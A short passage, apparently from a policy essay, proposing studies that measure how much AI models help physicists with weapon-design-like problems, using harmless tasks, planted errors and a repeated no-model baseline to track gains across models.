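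Universities could do part of the work without access to secrets. They could give physicists an unfamiliar but harmless engineering problem, let half of them use a model, plant errors in some of its answers and count how many the users catch. The result might overstate how much models help with weapon design, because the public literature on weapons has more gaps and uncorrected mistakes than the literature on harmless subjects. But it would test whether a weaker physicist with a model can match a stronger one without it, which is now mostly a matter of opinion.

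Bajema and Zarka recommend that governments support research to establish a baseline and then test a wide range of models frequently. If the tasks stayed the same, the organisers would need to run the group without a model only once and could compare every later model with that result. A series of small improvements would then no longer go unnoticed.
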